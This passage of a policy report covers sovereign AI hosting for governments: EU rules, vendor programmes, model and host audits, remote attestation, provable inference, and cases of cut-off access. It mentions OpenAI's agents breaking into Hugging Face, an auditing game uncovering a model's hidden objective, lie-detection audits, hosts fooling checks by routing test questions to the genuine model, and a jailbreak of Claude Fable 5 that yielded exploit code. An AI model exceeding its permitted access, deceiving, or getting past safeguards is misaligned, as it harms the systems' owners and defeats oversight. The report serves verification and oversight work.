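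CADA isn't law yet. Parliament and the Council of member states still have to agree on a text, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Members of Parliament say it should give Europe more control over essential technology and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026), from late November, suggests that the final version may drop the draft's advantages for European providers. The rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force, so a ministry that signs a contract now can't count on them before 2028.

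### Nvidia's and OpenAI's country programmes

Nvidia and OpenAI sell governments something broader than cloud space, and their offers are nearly opposites.

Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres with chips, networking and software, which in some cases take as little as 90 days to deploy. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries as of June 2026, often operated by a national telecoms company, such as Telconet in Ecuador. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia also wants governments as customers because the hyperscalers that buy most of its chips are designing their own.

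A government that buys an AI factory can train and run its own model there, and a domestic company can run the control plane. This gives the government more power to keep a model running than renting from a hyperscaler would. But, as with Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, the country depends on foreign suppliers again when it wants to expand or replace the machines. American export controls long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and switching to AMD or Intel chips would require rewriting a lot of code.

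Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI sells access to its models, adapts them to local languages and public services, and in some places helps finance data centres to run them. The brief counted 18 such initiatives, of which about half were linked to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and six were purely educational. OpenAI has said that it isn't trying to help countries own their models. The government can't inspect or retrain the underlying system. The brief expects Stargate sites to serve only OpenAI's models, so a country could host a large AI data centre and be unable to run its own model there.

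The British case shows how little an announcement secures. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project in 2026, without any order from Washington.

### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics call this "sovereignty washing". *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compares it to the railways and ports that European companies built and operated in the 19th century to extend their governments' power abroad. The paper argues that buyers of "sovereignty as a service" negotiate away the sovereignty they are paying for, because a company that sells software by subscription can turn the software off at the source when a government displeases the company.

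That is accurate for a cloud operated by a hyperscaler but wrong for a truly disconnected one, which can't receive a command to stop. Yew and colleagues don't separate the two. Their example of subscription software is Palantir's in the American defence department, and they give no case of a vendor switching off a government customer. They also suggest that Nvidia could use its position to collect valuable language data from client countries. This is possible, but they offer no evidence that it has happened, and an operator that controls its own network could check for it.

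The vendors' best argument is that they offer things governments could not otherwise get. The Stanford brief acknowledges that many of the programmes keep public records in the country and give local developers their first real access to GPUs. Without a hyperscaler's sovereign region, a small state with no cloud industry may have no large model. European providers such as France's OVHcloud, which the European Central Bank selected for its digital-euro project, offer an alternative, but they too rely on foreign chips.

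Vendors overstate what the customer controls. Microsoft says that customers of its disconnected product keep "complete control over their data and hardware". This is probably true, but it leaves out the software, which Microsoft writes and updates. A hyperscaler that sells customer-held keys as protection from foreign law in general is either making a worse mistake or hoping to mislead its customer.

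### If the ministry's host receives an order

Suppose the ministry of social affairs is in an EU country and runs its tuned model in a hyperscaler's local region. Then the US government forbids American companies to provide services to that country's government.

In an ordinary hyperscaler-operated region, the vendor would go to court and, unless a judge intervened quickly, suspend the account. The ministry would still have the weights on its own disks, but it would lose the caseworkers' accounts, the logs and any changes since the last backup. It would also have to find accelerators at the same time as every other ministry in the country. Under CADA, a benefits assistant might well need only level 1, which wouldn't have prevented any of this.

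On the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, the assistant might keep working, depending on whether the German subsidiaries could lawfully keep operating it, whether Amazon told them to stop, and whether their staff could maintain the system without help from Seattle. With a partner such as S3NS or Bleu, the assistant would very likely still be running on Monday, and the ministry would have some months to plan a move before the missing updates became dangerous. A disconnected installation would give the ministry at least as long, provided that someone in the country could repair the machines.

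A ministry that bought access to an adapted version of OpenAI's model would have no weights to move. It would keep its benefit rules and instructions but would have to retest them all on a different model.

The cheapest precautions work in all of these cases except the last. The ministry can store each new version of the weights outside the host's reach, serve the model with open-source software that can also run elsewhere, and pay a second host to keep some machines available. Better contract clauses mostly take lawyers' time. But several of the promises the ministry would pay extra for, such as European staff, separate systems and no foreign access, concern what happens inside the host's buildings. A contract gives the ministry a remedy only if it finds out that the host has broken them.

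## What technical checks can prove on someone else's machines

To check whether a host has kept its promises, the ministry needs two separate audits, because the host could serve a different model from the one that passed testing. The model audit covers what developers trained the model on and how it behaves. The host audit covers which software the company runs and whether it reads, logs or changes anything it shouldn't.

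### What an auditor can learn about the model

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each token. White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it to see what else it can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

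Black-box access, which lets an auditor question a model but not look inside it, is enough for some audits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what these auditors could see. Asking more questions helped much more than looking inside the model when the auditors had to estimate how differently it treats two groups of people. But access to the model's internals helped most in catching a developer who answers one question with the model's response to another. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance at this. Both experiments used tiny models with five inputs, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot.

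The third experiment tested how well auditors could detect lies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 replies but no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90. Those with only 100 replies and a view of one layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 replies and one layer scored 0.98. But even with full access, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditors had not seen in training. Access to a model's internals gives a ministry better evidence, but doesn't guarantee that it will find a problem it wasn't looking for.

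An auditor can use the weights to see how a model behaves and the training data to help explain why. They can search the data for passages that led to a wrong answer. Checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers save during training, can show when a behaviour appeared. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The game doesn't separate the value of the data from that of the weights, since the successful team had both.

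For Apertus, anyone can do all of this. A newspaper that opted out of AI crawling can check whether the published scripts exclude its site, and a historian can look up what the model read about a disputed referendum. Proving that the published data produced the published weights is harder. An auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Cryptographic proofs of training also exist. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, on models of up to 13 billion weights. Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens would make about 29 billion such samples, so only spot checks would be practical.

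| | Closed model over the internet | Ministry's tuned open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Within the company's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Examine its internals | If the company agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | If the company agrees | Only the ministry's own tuning data | Yes, after rebuilding it |
| Compare checkpoints | If the company agrees | Only from the ministry's own tuning | Yes, those released |
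| Repeat an audit years later | Only if the company keeps the version | Yes | Yes |

### Why owning the weights matters

The ministry of social affairs keeps its model's weights on its own disks, so its auditors can load a copy onto any suitable machine without asking the host, whether the public service runs on a state supercomputer or in a foreign cloud. The main gap in what they can examine is the training data of the open-weight model the ministry started from, which the ministry may never see, no matter where it runs its own version.

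A customer of a closed model depends on the access the company offers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outside access to leading models is often black-box only and at the developer's discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that even the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

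Companies restrict access partly because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. They can keep it restricted even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. A mid-sized ministry is unlikely to get more access than this for a routine check.

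The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may help a little. It asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. Their proposal concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, so a ministry that wants to know why a rented model misreads its benefit rules would still need a clause in its own contract to get that access.

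### Whether the host serves the right model

A host can save money by quietly swapping a model for a smaller one or a compressed copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer could detect the swap. In earlier work, software had learned to tell different developers' models apart by their style with about 98% accuracy, but it did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed copy. Asking the model its name didn't work reliably either, because the host can add a hidden instruction to give a false one. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

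Token probabilities gave better evidence, but in March 2025 several services, including Amazon's Bedrock, didn't supply them. A newer text-only test, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. It can detect a host that uses a different model for only a small share of requests.

A ministry that holds the weights has a much better option. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a verifier takes a question and the host's answer, then recomputes the answer with its own copy of the model, using the same settings and random seed. The verifier scores how far each of the host's tokens departs from the expected one. Machines running the correct model can round their calculations slightly differently, so the test is statistical. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that it still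 separates a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999 on the same scale as before.

The ministry could run this check on a few GPUs of its own, using a random sample of real questions that its own application has logged. The host would not know which answers the ministry would check. This probably gives more assurance for the money than any other check on a host, and a customer of a closed model can't do it. But it can't show whether the host kept a copy of the questions.

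### How remote attestation works

Confidential computing addresses that problem. The processor and the GPU encrypt data in use, with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. Remote attestation is a signed report from the hardware that lets a distant customer check which software started there. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the arrangement for an Intel processor with Nvidia's B200 GPUs. If the ministry used it for its weights in a foreign hyperscaler's local region, the process could go like this:

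1. The ministry packs the operating system, the program that runs the model and its settings into one image, and calculates the measurement that this image should produce. It encrypts the weights and uploads them with the image, but keeps the decryption key on its own server.
2. The host starts the image in a protected virtual machine. During start-up, the system computes a hash of each component, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and adds it to a running measurement.
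3. The ministry's server sends a random number. The processor returns a report that contains the measurement and this number, signed with a key that the host can't read. The random number prevents the host from sending an old report. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
4. The ministry's server checks the signatures against a chain of certificates that leads back to Intel and Nvidia, and checks that neither company has revoked them.
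5. If the measurement matches, the server sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. If it doesn't match, the host is left with a file it can't read.

The running measurement in step 2 typically follows the rule

m_i = H(m_{i−1} ‖ H(c_i))

where c_i is the i-th component, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined together. Each value depends on the one before, so changing a single character in any component changes the final measurement.

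In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched a similar scheme, in which a key server releases keys only when the start-up measurement matches, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

The caseworkers' questions need the same protection as the weights. The caseworkers' encrypted connection has to end inside the protected machine. If it ends at the hyperscaler's ordinary web server, the hyperscaler can read every question before passing it on.

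### What attestation leaves open

A matching report is good evidence that the approved software started on a genuine chip and that the operator can't read or alter its memory. The customer-held keys that vendors sell protect stored data but not a running model, so protecting the memory closes that gap. It also helps when foreign authorities demand data.

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the ministry built the image from source code it had inspected, a match shows that this image started. If it rents a managed platform and the hyperscaler builds the image, a match shows only that the software the hyperscaler chose started. In neither case does a match show whether the model gives citizens correct advice about their benefits.

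Attestation also doesn't keep the service running, because the host can still close the account or turn off the power. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 lists denial of service among the attacks the chip's confidential mode doesn't cover, as noze notes. The paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have found weaknesses in several generations of confidential-computing hardware, so the protection depends on up-to-date chips and firmware.

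Song objects that attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware. For this ministry, that means trusting Intel and Nvidia instead of the hyperscaler's staff. The two chip companies have far fewer opportunities to look at the ministry's data, but they are American, like the hyperscaler. The ministry's server also needs current certificates and revocation lists from both companies. If the companies stopped supplying these, the ministry might have to choose between accepting out-of-date evidence and leaving its model locked after a restart.

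### What confidential computing costs

Measurements of how much confidential mode slows Nvidia's recent chips vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an H100 processed 4–8% less text in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited 21–30% longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the slowdown on an H200 shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs.

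| Source | Chip and task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference | 4–8% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, inference | 21–30% longer waits |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, tuned inference | 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard inference software | 30–40% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% longer per step |

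Asad and Grunseid explain much of the variation. Calculations inside the GPU are hardly any slower, but each batch of instructions that the processor sends to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because it has to cross an encrypted channel. One standard program sent about 185 batches per step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without encryption and about 50% longer with it. Bundling the instructions and changing how the software copies results removed nearly all of the added time on a single GPU.

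The closest test to the ministry's case ran a compressed 72-billion-weight model on one B200. With the improved software, the performance loss was usually around 1% or less, and 6.5% at worst. On eight GPUs, which also have to encrypt the data they send one another, a larger model lost 14% of its performance with 256-token answers but only about 1% with 2,048-token answers. An assistant that gives short answers about benefits would therefore do better on one GPU if the model fits.

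Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from low slowdown figures, but they also published the high ones. They tested speed, not security. Their training result covers a single machine, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between GPUs and the network that large training runs rely on. A run on the scale of Apertus, which used 4,096 chips, would probably lose more than 13% of its speed.

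### Proving which work the host did

Other researchers want proof that doesn't depend on trusting the chip. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to one set of weights, then sends with an answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve. The system hides the weights, so it could also work for closed models. Its developers have used it on a model with 400 billion weights.

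The main obstacle is the amount of work a proof takes. Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve's default proof also covers only one token, and an answer that the host has cut short can still pass, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*.

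Sable, a competing system, proves the whole answer. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model took 92.5 seconds and cost about six cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as much work as running the model, so it could suit an occasional audit. But the proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86% of positions. The ministry would have to serve that version to citizens. Sable also gradually reveals the weights to whoever checks its proofs, which wouldn't matter to a ministry that already has the weights.

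Song's system leaves the normal serving software in place and checks random pieces of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the verifier checks k pieces, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If half the work is wrong, 20 checks would miss it about once in a million times. But a host can keep trying until the selected checks miss the errors, so Song's public version uses 315 checks. Its default setting still tolerates errors in just under half of the work, and lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 checks.

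For a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, a lighter version of Song's proof took about 100 times as long as the answer. Song suggests proving 1% of answers, chosen at random after the host has committed to all of them. That would roughly double the computing time, but a host that cheated on every answer would have only a 0.004% chance of escaping detection over 1,000 answers (0.99^1000).

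Some methods prove a later replay of the work rather than the original run. Lim and Yong (2026) warn in *Seal, Then Sample* that their proof of a replay is not evidence that the original run took place on the host's normal software. A proof that an answer came from the right model doesn't show that the host deleted the question.

Customers can also do some of the checking. With *Maverick* (2026), the customer's computer verifies the server's calculations as they arrive, with no extra work for the server. The customer's computer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data to check a model of about 400 gigabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a check for customers, such as a ministry, that pay a company to tune a closed model. The customer would recompute selected parts of the tuning inside protected hardware, where the company's weights can stay hidden.

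A government might also want to know whether a host is secretly training a model on machines reserved for inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded the current during permitted work. The monitor then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, after a median of three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is promising, but the test involved a single GPU and a very small model. The monitor also failed without warning if the operator ran training while the inspector was recording the permitted work.

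Most of the larger schemes are designed to check compliance with international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust. A state with its own supercomputer could do this for a model it trained on rented machines, if the host kept the necessary records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting AI chips with processors that would issue receipts for the work done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar certificates, but warns that an operator could mix in chips that don't log their work.

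### Which public programmes use these checks

Public programmes use checks on the model more visibly. Apertus offers outsiders the most access. South Korea's contest tests how the models behave but does not check the hosts that trained them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests closed models before release, on terms it must arrange with the companies.

Governments that buy access disclose less. Australia has a 12-month agreement with OpenAI, for example, but Lu and colleagues note that the details of such contracts are often secret, so outsiders can rarely tell what audit rights a government has.

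Attestation is already in commercial use. Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine its credentials only after its attestation report matches the expected values, according to noze. Announcements of national programmes usually describe the chips and their location but not how the machines start, so it is harder to tell which national models have this protection.

Apertus would be a good candidate even though its weights are public. People who use it on donated machines still ask private questions, and they can't easily tell which version is answering or what standing instructions it has been given. Public AI could publish the expected measurement for each release, and the chat software could then send questions only to machines whose measurements match.

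## What happened when access was cut off

A ministry can use technical checks to find out what its host is running, but they can't keep the host from turning it off. The best evidence on that risk comes from real interruptions. Only a few are well documented, and none involved a publicly funded model whose weights the government held. Their causes were a state's order, sanctions, a host's own rules and a commercial decision.

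### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

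Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered people abroad, people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no specific reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

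Anthropic complied with the directive the same evening. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

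Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it disappeared from those too. Even customers who had chosen a European region lost access, because the order applied to the model's developer.

### Washington's reasons

An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had said to the government that it could "jailbreak" the model, meaning get around its safeguards. According to the official, the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill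 Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, three of them from competitors, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

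The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, researchers from the Center tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are consistent only if officials thought that even very strong safeguards weren't enough for a model with these abilities.

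For a foreign government, the process may matter more than who was right. Kessler said that this kind of letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. An ally that relied on contacts in the State Department to object would have had no guarantee that they would see the letter before Anthropic did.

### Whether using a model is an export

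Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

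The weakest part of the order is its assumption that using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, distillation. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay answers that export law already faced this problem with ordinary software. A determined engineer can work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

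Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still pending when the letter went out.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order may well have been unlawful, but it worked for as long as the government wanted because the company subject to it obeyed before any judge could review it.

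### Who lost access, and what they used instead

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). That was true, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had probably used the week before. The June 2026 cut-off is therefore good evidence of how fast access can end, but not of how much damage this would do to a service that had run on the same model for a year.

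Switching still took some work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for programs that called the new models indirectly, for instance by automatically adopting the latest version. It also warned that companies might need to validate a replacement model before relying on it.

Public bodies that used the more powerful Mythos models for defence had more to lose. Canada's cyber defence agency had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off. The article is probably wrong about ENISA, because it also says the agency was still negotiating for access, and ENISA began testing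 Mythos 5 only in September.

Allied governments tried to get an exemption. Britain spent the weekend lobbying the White House and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission also raised the matter with Washington, because Anthropic could no longer grant access itself. The Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist" in some respects, according to the Grenada Chronicle, and used that week's G7 summit to look for a way to give trusted partners access.

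Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). That is sensible, but a second American model would have been a poor backup, because in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. However, the Commission could still use OpenAI's older GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

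European researchers disagreed about the remedy. In statements The Decoder collected, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European investment in models, chips and computing on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe would never match a model like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to data-centre investments and backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped in June, since no company can promise to disobey its own government. Trade threats might have helped, because they would have pressured the people who made the decision.

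### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left Fable 5 blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations whose access Anthropic restored were all American. Four days later the department withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

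Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to powerful new models, tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for the government's own tests.

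A foreign ministry that used Fable 5 to maintain its software would thus have got back a slightly different model, which refused more often because of talks between the company and the US government in which the ministry had no part. The order would have taken away the ministry's power to keep the model running and some of its power to direct it.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change". Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may hold a model back from foreign customers without waiting for a letter, and the customers may never learn why.

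### An email account in The Hague and a refinery in India

Sanctions can interrupt a service even when nobody orders the host to cut it off. In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). By May, Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025), an Associated Press report published by PBS. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

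The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never ended or suspended its services to the court (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Both statements can be true, since the court as a whole kept its service while one official lost his. The dispute is over who decided to cut him off. Microsoft says the court did, and the company later asked the British Parliament to correct the record of its evidence on the subject (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*).

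If Microsoft is right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor, presumably to protect the service for everyone else. A customer that depends on one host for everything can end up enforcing a foreign government's sanctions against its own staff.

Microsoft seems to have had some choice under the law. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, Microsoft told the New York Times that the judges had kept their accounts. The customer and host were the same as before and the sanctions were similar, so Microsoft had probably changed its policy. In October 2025 the court nevertheless confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

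Nayara Energy's case involved even less legal compulsion. Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. A few days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara employees' email and Teams accounts. Nayara switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of EU rules. Microsoft restored the accounts at the end of the month, before the court ruled.

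EU sanctions bind companies within the Union, and Microsoft has large subsidiaries there, so its caution was understandable. But the sanctions came from neither Microsoft's home country nor Nayara's. A government that assesses a host only by where it is headquartered will miss this risk, because a hyperscaler does business almost everywhere and many governments can penalize it.

### When the host decides for itself

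In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a review and then, without being told to by any government, disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, announced the decision on 25 September.

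Microsoft said that it reached this decision without reading the unit's files, relying on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. From these it knew how much storage the unit was using and where, and what Microsoft employees had written about the work. Encrypting the files would therefore not have kept the unit from losing access.

The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon instead. Unlike customers of Fable 5, the unit had seven weeks' warning of the cut-off from the press and could find another American company willing to take it as a customer.

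Stargate UK was a different kind of interruption because the service had never started. In September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced that they would run OpenAI's models in Britain for customers concerned about jurisdiction, including public services. They planned to use up to 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 later. In 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. British users could still use OpenAI's models hosted elsewhere, but the country did not get the local capacity it had been promised.

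| Case | Cause | Who carried it out | Warning | Fallback | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | State order | Anthropic | None | Older Claude models, competitors' models | US lifted the order after 18 days |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Sanctions on one official | Microsoft or the court (disputed) | Unclear | Proton Mail | Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software |
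| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Caution over EU sanctions | Microsoft | Little or none | Indian email provider | Microsoft restored service within two weeks |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Host's own rules | Microsoft | Seven weeks of publicity | Move to another host | Microsoft kept the services disabled |
| Stargate UK, 2026 | Commercial choice | OpenAI | Not applicable | OpenAI's models, served from elsewhere | Project on hold |

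### Which levers would reach a government's own model

Suppose again that the ministry of social affairs runs its tuned open-weight model in a foreign hyperscaler's local region and keeps a copy of the weights on its own disks. A letter like the one to Anthropic would have little direct effect on this model, because the developer of the original open-weight model cannot switch it off. American export rules also exempt software that its developer has published widely, as Harvard Law Review notes, so the ministry would have a good argument that the weights it started from are exempt. If it had instead tuned a closed American model under licence, that argument would fail because the weights would be unpublished American technology.

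The United States did briefly have a rule on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the larger version of Apertus needed about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

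That is about a sixteenth of the threshold, and Apertus was exempt anyway because its weights are public. Future rules could set a lower threshold, but a rule meant for the most powerful systems would not cover most publicly funded models because they are too small.

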